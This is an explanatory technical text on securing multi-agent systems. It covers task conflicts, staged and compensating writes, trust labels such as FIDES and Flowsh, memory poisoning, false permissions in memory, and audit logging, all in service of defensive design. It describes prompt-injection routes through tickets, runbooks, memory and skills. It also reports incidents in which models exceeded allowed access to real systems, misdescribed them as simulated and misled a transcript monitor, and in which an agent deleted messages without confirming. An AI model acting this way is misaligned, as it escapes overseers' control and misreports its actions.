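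Software can enforce more of the second assumption. CoAgent assembles each request itself and lets the agent fill in only certain fields. But somebody still has to declare each tool's effects. CoAgent can give this job to another agent, the ToolSmith, which built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks. The ToolSmith cannot change the target system but can read all of it, which is hard to reconcile with least privilege. If it overlooks one of a tool's effects, CoAgent may miss a conflict.

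For some actions, code can make the judgement that CoAgent leaves to a model. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a system that records the conditions justifying an action and rechecks those that a change affects. Suppose an agent proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval. The refund can still proceed if the limit falls to £90 during the wait, but ATR blocks it if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already issued the refund.

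The final check must be part of the same operation as the refund, or another worker could issue the refund just after the check. If a separate system stores the limit, the payment system must check that limit too. ATR gave the intended result in all 210,000 test runs, but these repeated only 15 cases, and developers had written the conditions by hand. ATR is better suited to refunds than to open-ended repairs, where nobody can list every condition in advance.

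### Recording each task's footprint

Detecting a conflict requires knowing what each agent has read and written. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released in October 2026 ahead of journal publication) calls the record of these reads and writes a task's state footprint. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. The footprint covers three scopes of state, including the state of the orchestrator, the software that assigns tasks to agents.

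| Scope | Examples | Who can observe it? | Can software reverse it? | Can software reproduce it after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model's context, unsaved files | Only the agent | Yes, from a snapshot | The files, but not the context |
| Orchestrator | The plan, each task's status | The orchestrator | Yes | Yes, from its log |
| External | Code repositories, databases, web services | Everyone | Only if it staged the change; otherwise it must compensate | Only if repeating the operation is harmless |

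Mraz and colleagues ran four coding tasks with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as planners and workers. They compared four ways of scheduling the subtasks: one at a time, in parallel with little coordination, in the planned order, and in the planned order with an added ordering for any tasks whose footprints conflicted.

The clearest results came from a task to remove an outdated argument from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent changes the central component while others update the code that uses it. Two agents with separate assignments may still edit the same test file, and one may overwrite the other's work without causing any tests to fail.

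Running the Django subtasks one at a time gave a correct result. Following only the planned task order took about 40 per cent less time but gave a wrong result. When given the failed plan, the planner found the missing dependencies. The repaired plan was correct and 1.23 times as fast as running one subtask at a time, a time saving of about 19 per cent. The repair therefore lost roughly half of the original time saving, and an operator would also have had to run the failed plan first.

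Coordination made less difference in the other tasks. One had detailed instructions and a list of files, and even uncoordinated agents corrected earlier faults themselves, finishing up to 2.4 times as fast. Two others had vaguer descriptions, and every planner produced a defective plan, whatever the order of execution. Using Opus instead of Haiku as the worker, with Haiku still planning, hardly changed the conflict rate.

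Mraz and colleagues doubt that full serialisability suits long agent runs with nested subtasks, and would instead set a separate isolation level for each kind of resource. CoAgent's results don't settle whether full serialisability suits such runs, because its main tests involved only two agents at a time and the canary run lasted about half a minute.

### Holding changes until the task is complete

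Software can avoid many repairs by staging writes, which means preparing changes without making them final. The Cordon system (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies an agent's local changes to a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox, then checks the whole sequence of actions before releasing anything.

Checking an agent's calls together can catch faults that checks on single calls miss. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to the engineers' channel. Each step is routine, but together they would publish the key. In 45 risky test workflows, unprotected agents always committed an effect that broke the rules. Adapted versions of existing defences prevented this in 14 of the workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45.

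Atomix also makes a task wait until earlier work on the same resources has finished, and it handles tools differently depending on whether their effects can be undone. When a travel agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email until the whole booking succeeds. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

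Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which the workflow failed or was abandoned, so its email should not have gone out. A method that relied only on undoing earlier steps sent 400 of the emails. Atomix sent none, and still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of successful workflows. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 unwanted emails went out.

Like other checks in the harness, staging protects only the calls that pass through it. When a task has two irreversible effects, the first may succeed and the second fail. For example, if the shop's agent sends a payment and the email that follows fails, Atomix can report the problem but can't reverse the payment.

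### Compensating for changes already made

A compensating action, such as cancelling a hotel booking for a fee, offsets an earlier change. It is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes.

Least privilege can prevent an agent from undoing its own mistakes. Suppose a shop lets an agent create discount codes but not delete them. The agent cannot remove a code it created by mistake, but permission to delete codes would also let it remove those that staff had created. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy allowing an action should also authorise the action that reverses or offsets it. It is probably safest to give that authority to recovery software instead of the agent, and to limit it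 to codes created during the same task. The recovery software's credential must also outlast the agent's, because people may discover a mistake after the task has ended.

Undoing a single change, like restoring a backup, can erase other people's later work. In one experiment in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent edited a file, another writer added to it, and restoring the saved original removed both changes. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so comparing it with its original state would have indicated a perfect recovery.

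Recovery software should therefore check for later changes before restoring anything. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, preserved the other writer's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the software left the conflict unresolved.

### Choosing write permissions by what can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi rate tool calls from R0 to R4. R0 covers reads, R1 covers changes that software can undo exactly, and R2 covers changes that leave a small difference after being undone, which the principal accepts. R3 includes destructive changes within a closed system, and R4 includes sending content to outsiders and any call the classifier does not recognise.

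An R1 rating requires that the earlier state was recorded in full, that the principal already has authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An agent's logged price change does not meet the second requirement if only an administrator can change the price back.

An operator can use these distinctions to decide which write permissions to grant and on what terms. The examples below are for the shop.

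| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Suitable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a product description | Yes, if software has saved the old text and nobody has edited it since | Allow it only if the description has not changed since the agent read it |
| Create a discount code | Partly; deleting the code does not reverse purchases made with it | Allow a small number of low-value codes |
| Email a customer | No | Hold the message until the task succeeds |
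| Restart the payments application | The application recovers, but interrupted sales may be lost | Require approval or restrict it to payment incidents |
| Delete the orders table | Only from a backup, which may lack recent orders | Leave it out of the capability ceiling |

The payments example shows why checking that an action is reversible cannot replace assessing the harm it could do. A restart is technically easy to reverse, but it can be expensive during a busy sale.

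The ratings are still uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, and rates 333 of them as R0 and 31 as R1. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings with AI assistance, 75 matched the register and 67 were higher. Operators should therefore check the ratings for their own tools, preferably by testing a recovery.

The ratings also did not reduce the number of approval requests. In a replay of 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, the researchers' system would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule that distinguished reads from writes. Reversibility is more useful for deciding which actions to limit, delay or forbid.

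A permission's risk rating can also become wrong when another agent gains access to the same data. When only one agent edits product descriptions, restoring the old text undoes its mistakes. Once a second agent starts copying those descriptions into advertisements, a mistake can remain in the advertisements after the original text is restored, so the first agent's write permission carries more risk than when the operator granted it.

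## When can an agent rely on what another agent has written?

An agent that copies another agent's mistake into an advertisement spreads the mistake, but it can do more harm when it uses another agent's writing to decide what to do.

Suppose the online shop keeps a runbook, a shared document that lists known faults and their remedies. A support agent can only read customers' tickets and add entries to the runbook. A trader who uses the shop's catalogue feed writes in a ticket that the feed has failed since the last release and that version 4.1 worked. The support agent summarises this in the runbook as "Feed errors: return to version 4.1". A week later the feed fails again. A deployment agent, which may install any released version of the catalogue application, finds the entry and installs 4.1. This brings back a security flaw the shop had fixed.

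Both agents had permission for what they did. The trader may have made an honest guess or may have wanted the flaw back, and the permission checks would have passed either way.

### Who gave the authority, and where the text came from

Surapani and colleagues record authority and content in two separate graphs, each a set of points joined by arrows. The delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom. Here it runs from the engineer who set up the deployment task, through the shop, to the deployment agent and the deployment service. The support agent is not on this path because it passed no permission to anyone.

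The provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can go. Here it runs from the trader to the ticket, the support agent, the runbook, the deployment agent and the call that installs version 4.1. The delegation graph permits the deployment agent to install that version, but the provenance graph shows that the text behind the call began as a stranger's guess, which should not be able to prompt a deployment.

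Narrower permissions for the support agent would not have helped, because it already had only those its job required. Authority should narrow at each step of the delegation graph, but the influence of what an agent writes does not automatically narrow with it. In this case, a customer's guess gained credibility as it was passed along and became an official remedy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that errors can spread through a shared store faster than checks on each agent can contain them, because every agent trusts the store.

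### Biba's rules and information-flow labels

Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model addresses this kind of influence. It ranks programs and data by integrity, meaning how far others can rely on them. A program may not read data ranked below it, because the data could corrupt the program, or write data ranked above it, because the program could corrupt the data. Under these rules, the deployment agent could not read an entry based on a ticket, and the support agent could not write in a trusted runbook. Either rule would have prevented the bad deployment, but the shop could then never use a customer's report in a repair.

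A more flexible version, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read less reliable data but then lowers the program's level. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agents' memory, applies the same idea to anything an agent derives from what it has read. A derived memory gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and only the owner can raise it.

Information-flow control puts such rules into practice by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as software copies and combines the data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. The symbol ⊔, called a join, gives the label of anything made from both:

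T ⊔ U = U

Suppose the support agent's entry draws on an engineer's release notes, labelled T, and the trader's ticket, labelled U. The whole entry is labelled U, including the parts from the release notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a language model processes its context as one stream that may combine several sources. Software therefore can't reliably tell which words of a summary the ticket influenced.

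A label can also list the people who may have influenced the data. The release notes would then have the label {engineer}, the ticket {trader} and the entry {engineer, trader}. A confidentiality label instead lists the people who may read the data, and combining sources keeps only the readers they share. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one source, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

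Integrity labels indicate where text came from, not whether it is true. If the engineer had written the mistaken advice about version 4.1, the entry would have been labeled T and the deployment would have gone ahead.

### When everything becomes untrusted

If one label covers an agent's whole conversation, reading a single ticket makes everything after it untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, notes that combining a session's labels makes most of its memory unusable, so it labels each memory item separately.

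Costa and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark to measure how much their rules reduced task completion. The rules blocked consequential actions, such as payments, once untrusted text had entered the agent's context. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
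| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks, with one label for the whole context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Label checks, with untrusted text hidden from the planner (FIDES) | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Travel was an exception because many of its tools could run in an untrusted context as long as they did not leak private data.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

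FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, recovers some of the lost work by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses tool calls. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, sent as a message to a colleague:

1. The planner calls a tool that reads the emails.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the planner's context stays trusted.
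3. The planner passes the variable to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for a summary. FIDES stores the result in another untrusted variable.
4. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the summary variable. The policy allows this because the decision to send and the choice of recipient came from the user.

An instruction planted in an email might still make the summary empty or misleading, but it could not change the recipient.

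Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the untrusted text. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to a choice from a short list. For example, the deployment agent could ask which of five approved repairs a runbook entry supports. The trader might still influence that choice, but could not add a sixth repair. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they evaluated on AgentDojo.

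Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the agent without label checks. With the checks, none succeeded once Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that did no harm. When FIDES hid text but had its policy checks off, it allowed 21 attacks, so hiding text was not enough by itself.

The remaining loss of useful work was partly deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's average lead over the agent with a single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Current models would probably handle the variables better, but they would still have to stop when a task depends on an untrusted instruction.

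CaMeL, which Ji and colleagues tricked into admitting a stranger to a house, uses a similar split between two models. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what tools return. FIDES lets the planner open a variable and read everything in it, but the context then becomes untrusted and the planner is permitted fewer actions from then on.

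Kolluri and colleagues' agent, PRUDENTIA, can also ask a person to endorse untrusted text before opening it, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email contains ten errands, the person makes one decision instead of approving ten tool calls. On AgentDojo, using the model o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 human decisions over all its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2 per cent of tasks, and FIDES completed 75.7 per cent.

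One careless endorsement could also release all ten actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes endorsement more narrowly, as trusting selected data for a defined purpose. An engineer might endorse the runbook entry's description of the fault but not its remedy.

### Labels that stay with a file

The support agent's session ended a week before the deployment agent read the runbook, so a label kept only for that session would have been lost. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell, the program through which an agent runs commands, that stores each label with its file. A later command that reads the file inherits the label, even in a new conversation, and the agent's commands cannot alter the label.

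Flowsh lets a command change files only in a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks the label of everything the command read against the rules for each file it changed. If untrusted data may have influenced a protected file, a person must approve or reject all of the command's changes together. Network requests need a check before they are sent, because they can't be undone.

Each file has only one label, so adding untrusted text makes the whole file untrusted. If the shop kept its runbook in one file, the first ticket summary added to it would make the engineers' entries untrusted too. Keeping each entry in a separate file would avoid this.

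Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. With a simulated approver who never made a mistake, Flowsh's agents completed 88.2 per cent of runs and asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task. Agents in a permissive sandbox, which required approval for every action whose safety it could not guarantee, completed 96.1 per cent but asked 6.7 times per completed task. When nobody was available to give approval, Flowsh's agents completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. No attack succeeded in that setting, although the test gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the model had read the planted text. On these tasks, Flowsh's agents took 22 to 25 per cent longer than agents in the permissive sandbox.

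### How planted text persists in memory

Many agents keep a memory that carries facts and preferences from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one piece of planted text could influence later work. The researchers put the text in a single tool result during the first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions, where the text could influence it only through its memory. The results below are for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, on 93 task sequences, each limited to one kind of work.

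| Memory system | Runs that stored at least part of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that acted on it | Runs with at least one later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

How a system processes memories made a large difference. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and often dropped the planted text. Graphiti almost always stored it, but its searches return short statements about how things are related, and these could omit the planted text. When the researchers refined the text for each memory system, the share of runs with a later action rose to between 30 and 71 per cent.

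Deleting a planted entry may not remove its influence, because an agent that acts on the entry can write a new memory about what it did. In the runs shown in the table, agents retrieved such a later copy in 18 to 40 per cent of the tasks where they retrieved planted text, sometimes along with the original. An operator therefore needs provenance records to find everything derived from a bad entry.

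The effect weakened when the memory already contained about 50 ordinary conversations. Agents then acted on the text in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta. Relevance to the current task also mattered in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), where agents retrieved planted memories in 94 to 98 per cent of closely related tasks but only 13 to 18 per cent of distant ones. When agents retrieved a planted memory in a related task, the share of the time they used it ranged from 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3.1. Runbooks are worrying because agents consult them when the entries match their task.

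### False permissions in memory

MemoryDojo tested agents reading their own memories after an attack. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) is closer to the runbook example because one model wrote the memory and another acted on it, with no attacker.

In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches only. Later, a purchasing record that cannot change permissions lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writing model adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the acting model places a $6,000 order for them.

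The researchers tested seven writing models and two acting models on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When the writer summarised the full history once into structured records, the acting model carried out 0.8 per cent of unauthorised requests. When the writer updated its records step by step, without seeing the earlier history again, the rate was 27.7 per cent. When memory contained a false permission, the acting model used it in 99.0 per cent of trials. When the correct record replaced the false one, the acting model took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

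A source filter kept a permission only if every source it cited had the power to grant permissions. This cut unauthorised actions from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but the share of legitimate requests carried out fell from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three updates worked better, reducing unauthorised actions to 4.3 per cent without blocking more legitimate work. However, it used up to three times as much input text, and the errors could return with the next few updates.

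The cases were synthetic, and the acting models could consult only memory. At the shop, an enforcement point with its own permission records would refuse an order outside the agent's capability ceiling, regardless of what the agent remembered. Restrictions that exist only as text have no such protection. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 case in which software condensed an email agent's context and dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages it had only been asked to review.

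### Stricter rules for control-plane state

An error in a task template affects every later run that uses the template, while an error in a product description affects only one page. Changes to control-plane state, such as templates and logs, can also weaken the checks that would otherwise catch a mistake. If the deployment agent can edit its own template, it can add a permission for its next task, even though its permission ceiling is fixed during the current one. If it can edit the logs, it can change the evidence the operator uses to write the next template.

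Christodorescu and colleagues define a system's trusted computing base as the part that its security depends on and that an attacker cannot influence. Permission rules that an agent can rewrite after reading a ticket do not meet that definition. Reusable instructions need similar care. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared text planted in the current conversation, in memory and in skills, and found agents most vulnerable to text planted in skills, which they follow repeatedly, as they do task templates.

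Operators can easily overlook a file that controls what software will run. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a sandbox modelled on Claude Code's settings blocked changes to important configuration files, but one attack wrote to a code editor's task settings and succeeded in all three runs. An operator would be safer listing the few places where an agent may write than trying to list every place that needs protection.

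### Four ways to control writing

The shop can control who writes to shared material, what happens to a proposed change, and which copy other agents read.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Suitable use at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-writer store | Other agents changing the record directly | The writer accepts a bad request or misses a real change | Current permissions |
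| Versioned proposals | A change silently replacing the accepted text | An agent reads a proposal as if it were accepted | New runbook entries |
| Review before adoption | Unchecked text gaining trust | The reviewer is careless or relies on the same bad source | Remedies and task templates |
| Read-only mount | The agent changing the files it reads | The files were already wrong, or the agent can change them by another route | Rules, templates and the accepted runbook |

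A single writer works best as ordinary software that applies fixed rules. Cerruti and colleagues tested a version in which a model only reported what had changed and software updated the permission records. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4 to 9.3 per cent, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.0 to 68.6 per cent, because the model often failed to report new permissions. The approver should therefore enter changes to current permissions without going through a model.

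Versioned proposals suit runbook entries because they let the support agent keep contributing. Each proposal should include its label, its sources and the version it would replace. Software can use that version to detect whether someone has changed the entry in the meantime.

An entry moves from untrusted to trusted through review, so the reviewer needs evidence beyond the entry itself. For the feed fault, an engineer could check the release history to see why the shop had abandoned version 4.1. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires support from at least two independent principals before a memory gains authority, a rule based on the separation of duties in the Clark–Wilson integrity model of 1987. Two agents that have read the same ticket would not count as independent. Approval should apply only to the exact text the engineer read. Christodorescu and colleagues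 describe a similar safeguard in browsers, which check that an outside script has not changed since a website's developer approved it.

A read-only mount lets an agent's commands read files but not change them. It protects the files firmly without relying on a model's judgement, but it can't be applied to every file. In Kim and colleagues' tests, agents completed 47.1 per cent of office tasks and 1.9 per cent of command-line tasks in a sandbox that made all files read-only and allowed network access only to software package sites.

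The shop could combine these arrangements by letting the support agent write proposals in its own folder and giving the deployment agent a read-only copy of the entries engineers have accepted. The deployment agent could then rely on an entry for the fault and software versions the engineer checked. If the engineers withdraw an entry, the shop should store the withdrawal separately from the agents' saved sessions. *ClawMMU* points out that restoring an agent from a checkpoint also restores its old memory, which could include the advice to return to version 4.1.

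## What can an operator not observe directly?

If the shop's engineers withdraw a bad runbook entry, they also need to find out what the agents have already done because of it. Each log covers only part of an action, and the parts can be hard to connect.

### One deletion in five records

Suppose the catalogue slows down overnight, and the alert agent concludes that a table holds too many expired special offers. Its task template lets it run diagnostic scripts but not delete anything from the database. The agent writes a script that counts the expired offers and then deletes them, and the harness runs it. The script logs in with the catalogue application's password, which somebody left in a file on the same machine. The deletion command contains a wrong date, so the script also deletes offers that are still running. The entries below are invented.

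| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model transcript | The script, the agent's reasons and the printed result, "212 expired offers removed" | What the script did to the database |
| Harness log | A call at 03:12 to run `cleanup.py` for task 881, which the engineer started; allowed; finished without an error | The commands that the script sent |
| Operating system log | A process, started by the harness, that opened a password file and connected to the database | The task, the engineer and the meaning of the traffic |
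| Network log | An encrypted connection from the agent's machine to the database, lasting 94 seconds | The contents of the connection |
| Database audit log | A deletion of 9,480 rows from `offers` by the login `catalogue_app` | The script, the agent and the engineer |

The transcript gives the wrong number because the script printed how many offers it had counted, not how many it deleted. Only the database log has the right number, and it lists the deletion under the catalogue application. Even this much is visible only if the shop had turned on detailed auditing in both the operating system and the database, which many companies do not do.

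### Where the gaps come from

The catalogue application and the agent use the same login all night, so the database log doesn't show which of them made a given change. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents erases accountability, and sharing one between an agent and an application has the same effect.

Delegation can also hide the person behind a request, for example when a server drops earlier actors from a token. Surapani and colleagues use "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability.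 That goes too far, because the other 72 per cent could include organisations that can trace actions in every environment but one.

The script is a child process, a program that another program started. The harness can log when the script starts and finishes, but not what it does in between. Remote tool servers cause a similar problem. If the agent calls a supplier's MCP server, the shop can log the call, but only the supplier can log which other systems the server then contacts.

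Encryption hides an agent's deletion commands from the network log. A proxy could decrypt the traffic, but it would then handle passwords and customer data, so it would need protection too.

Some effects appear only later. At 03:14 nothing has failed, but at six o'clock another program rebuilds the shop's prices from the `offers` table, and customers start paying full price. That program's log shows a successful run. Conflicts between agents, such as the one that left a canary with the wrong image, can also leave only successful log entries.

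### Missing records and unconnected records

In the example, the shop had turned on database auditing, so it has a record of the 9,480 deleted rows, but nothing in that record refers to task 881. An investigator could compare times, but the catalogue application may have made hundreds of changes in the same minute. Without auditing, the shop would have no record of the deletions, and nobody could create one afterwards.

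If a record is missing, some component needs to start logging it before the next incident. Records that exist but can't be linked need a shared identifier that passes from the harness to the tool to the database. The script can't supply this identifier reliably, because the agent writes the script and could omit the identifier or copy one from another task. A separate database login for each task works better, because the database records the login regardless of what the script contains.

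Records can also become impossible to connect as they age. Surapani and colleagues point out that investigators need every log in the chain to remain available and searchable. If the shop keeps database logs for a week and harness logs for three months, only the harness logs will remain for a fault that it discovers in the second week.

Operators can easily overlook a logging failure, because a gap in the records looks the same as a period without activity. Silverlock says operators should make such gaps explicit. One way is to number the records and have each component write an entry at regular intervals, even when there is no activity to record.

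### What to record

Microsoft recommends logging a set of fields for every agent action. Silverlock's design includes an Agent Activity Log, which collects records from the software that issues credentials, checks permissions, runs tools and controls the network.

| Question | Microsoft's fields | Agent Activity Log |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | Agent identity; "on behalf of" user | Current actor; person or system that started the task |
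| With what authority? | Role used; effective scope | Task template; scope requested and scope resolved; policy result; current Trust Ratchet state |
| What did the agent do, and to what? | Action; resource | Operation; resource or destination |
| What was the result? | Not listed separately | Outcome; where available, the scope and sensitivity of the data returned and the bytes transferred |
| Which component enforced the decision? | Not listed separately | Enforcing component |
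| How do the records connect? | Timestamps; correlation identifiers | Identifier for the whole task; correlation identifiers |

Many companies already gather security records in one central system. Silverlock argues that the weakness is in the application code, which often logs an agent's activity without distinguishing a read from a deletion. The Agent Activity Log records whether each action read, created, updated or deleted data, and how much. Reading 10,000 records poses a different risk from changing them. The log should also let an operator search by agent or by person to find everything agents have done on one employee's behalf.

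These fields would not have solved the whole problem in the example. The Agent Activity Log covers only actions that pass through its control points, so it would contain the command to run the script and the connection to the database, but the shop would still need the database's own audit log to find the deletion command. Neither list includes the previous contents of changed data, so the shop would have to restore the lost offers from a backup or a history of the table.

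### The cost of keeping records

A full record of an agent's work may contain customers' addresses, confidential documents and passwords that the agent happened to read. Surapani and colleagues note that this makes the log a valuable target. If an operator restricts an agent's access to customer data but copies everything the agent reads into a log open to the whole engineering department, it undoes much of that restriction.

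Silverlock says that useful logging doesn't require storing every prompt, response and network packet. For the deletion, the shop could log the command, table, row count and task, but leave out customers' details. It should also limit who can read the log and decide how long to keep it.

A record of how an agent's actions relate also becomes slow to search, because one task can involve dozens of tool calls, several sub-agents and searches over thousands of documents. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This saves space, but an action that seemed low-risk may turn out to be the start of an incident, and only a summary of it would remain.

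### Append-only and tamper-evident storage

Append-only storage accepts new records but blocks edits and deletions. It protects the log from the agent and from anyone else with ordinary write access, but an administrator of the storage may still be able to turn off the restriction.

Tamper-evident storage does not prevent changes, but it lets people detect them. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. The code for each record *r* also depends on the code before it:

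*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

If somebody changes the deletion's row count from 9,480 to 212, that record's code no longer matches, and correcting it would change every later code. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, or delete the last few records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The shop therefore has to send the latest code regularly to a place where that person cannot alter it. Records written since the last code was sent remain unprotected.

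*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 71 works relevant to tracing agents' actions. The descriptions of the tracing systems it covers do not establish any guarantee that tampering would be detectable. That may not matter to an engineer debugging the shop's own agent, but an outside auditor would have to trust the company under investigation not to have edited its log.

Tamper evidence can conflict with privacy because removing a customer's details from an old record breaks the chain. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting only the record's structure, meaning its entries, their links and their order. An auditor could then detect deleted or rearranged entries without seeing what the agent read, but might lack the details needed to check whether the agent acted properly.

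Neither kind of storage makes a record true or complete. An unaltered log can preserve the agent's claim that it removed 212 offers even if the claim is false, and it omits any database command that nobody logged. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues explain that a signature can prove that the holder of the engineer's key approved a task, but not that the engineer intended the particular deletion that followed.

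### From a sequence of events to a cause

If the alert agent had read a runbook entry that recommended removing expired offers and then written the script a minute later, a good log would contain both events in order, but it would not establish that the first caused the second. Wang and colleagues distinguish links between events by how an investigator learns of them.

| Possible link | How the shop could know |
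|---|---|
| The harness started the script | Software recorded it directly |
| The runbook entry caused the agent to write the script | Investigators infer it, usually from an experiment |
| The entry was a good reason for the deletion | A person or model judges the contents |
| The agent acted because of the entry, according to its explanation | The agent declared it |

To test the second link, investigators can save the state of the task just before the agent wrote the script, remove the runbook entry and run the agent again. If it stops proposing deletions, the entry probably mattered. Each possible cause needs its own replay, so if the agent read 30 documents, investigators would need at least 30 replays. The shop would also need a copy of the database as it was that night, so that the replays could not delete real data.

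Operators still need such experiments even if they keep more detailed logs. Wang and colleagues advise them to record each step and spend the rest of their budget on making runs replayable, rather than on recording the process word by word. Without replays, they argue, auditors can reconstruct what happened but should not claim that removing a particular document or sub-agent would have changed the outcome.

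Researchers also lack good ways to measure how complete these records are. None of the 25 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to an action and its repair. They also found no agreed way to measure what share of a run's events a log has captured, because a missing event leaves nothing to count. A developer could compare a log with an exhaustive record from a specially instrumented test run, but that would not prove that the log is as complete in production. Wang and colleagues followed citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed relevant systems and benchmarks.

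### Why the agent's account is not enough

When the alert agent reported 212 deleted offers, it was honestly repeating what the script printed. Planted text can also distort an agent's account, so Silverlock wants the authoritative record to come from software outside the model. Microsoft similarly warns that a log containing only the model's responses looks like an audit trail but is useless in an investigation.

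Anthropic had to revise its conclusions after relying too much on a model's account. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

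The model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the systems it reached as simulated. Anthropic later showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that a system was real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. In an earlier account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had accepted that the model believed it was in a simulation. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

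The model's reasoning also misled a monitor, a second model that reviews transcripts afterwards. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when they included only the instructions, tool calls and results.

In another incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real, said so and stopped. The monitor flagged the run when it had the model's explanations, but not when it received only the instructions, actions and results. Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to recognise from the transcript alone. An operator could therefore review runs both with and without the agent's explanations, and treat the explanations as leads to check against other records.

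The same incident shows why one replay is not enough. When Anthropic reran the research model from edited points in its transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs, so its decision to stop may have been partly luck.

### The written policy and the access actually in force

Under the written policy for Anthropic's tests, the models had no internet access. According to Anthropic's July account, neither it nor the partner that built the test environments knew that the models did have access. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

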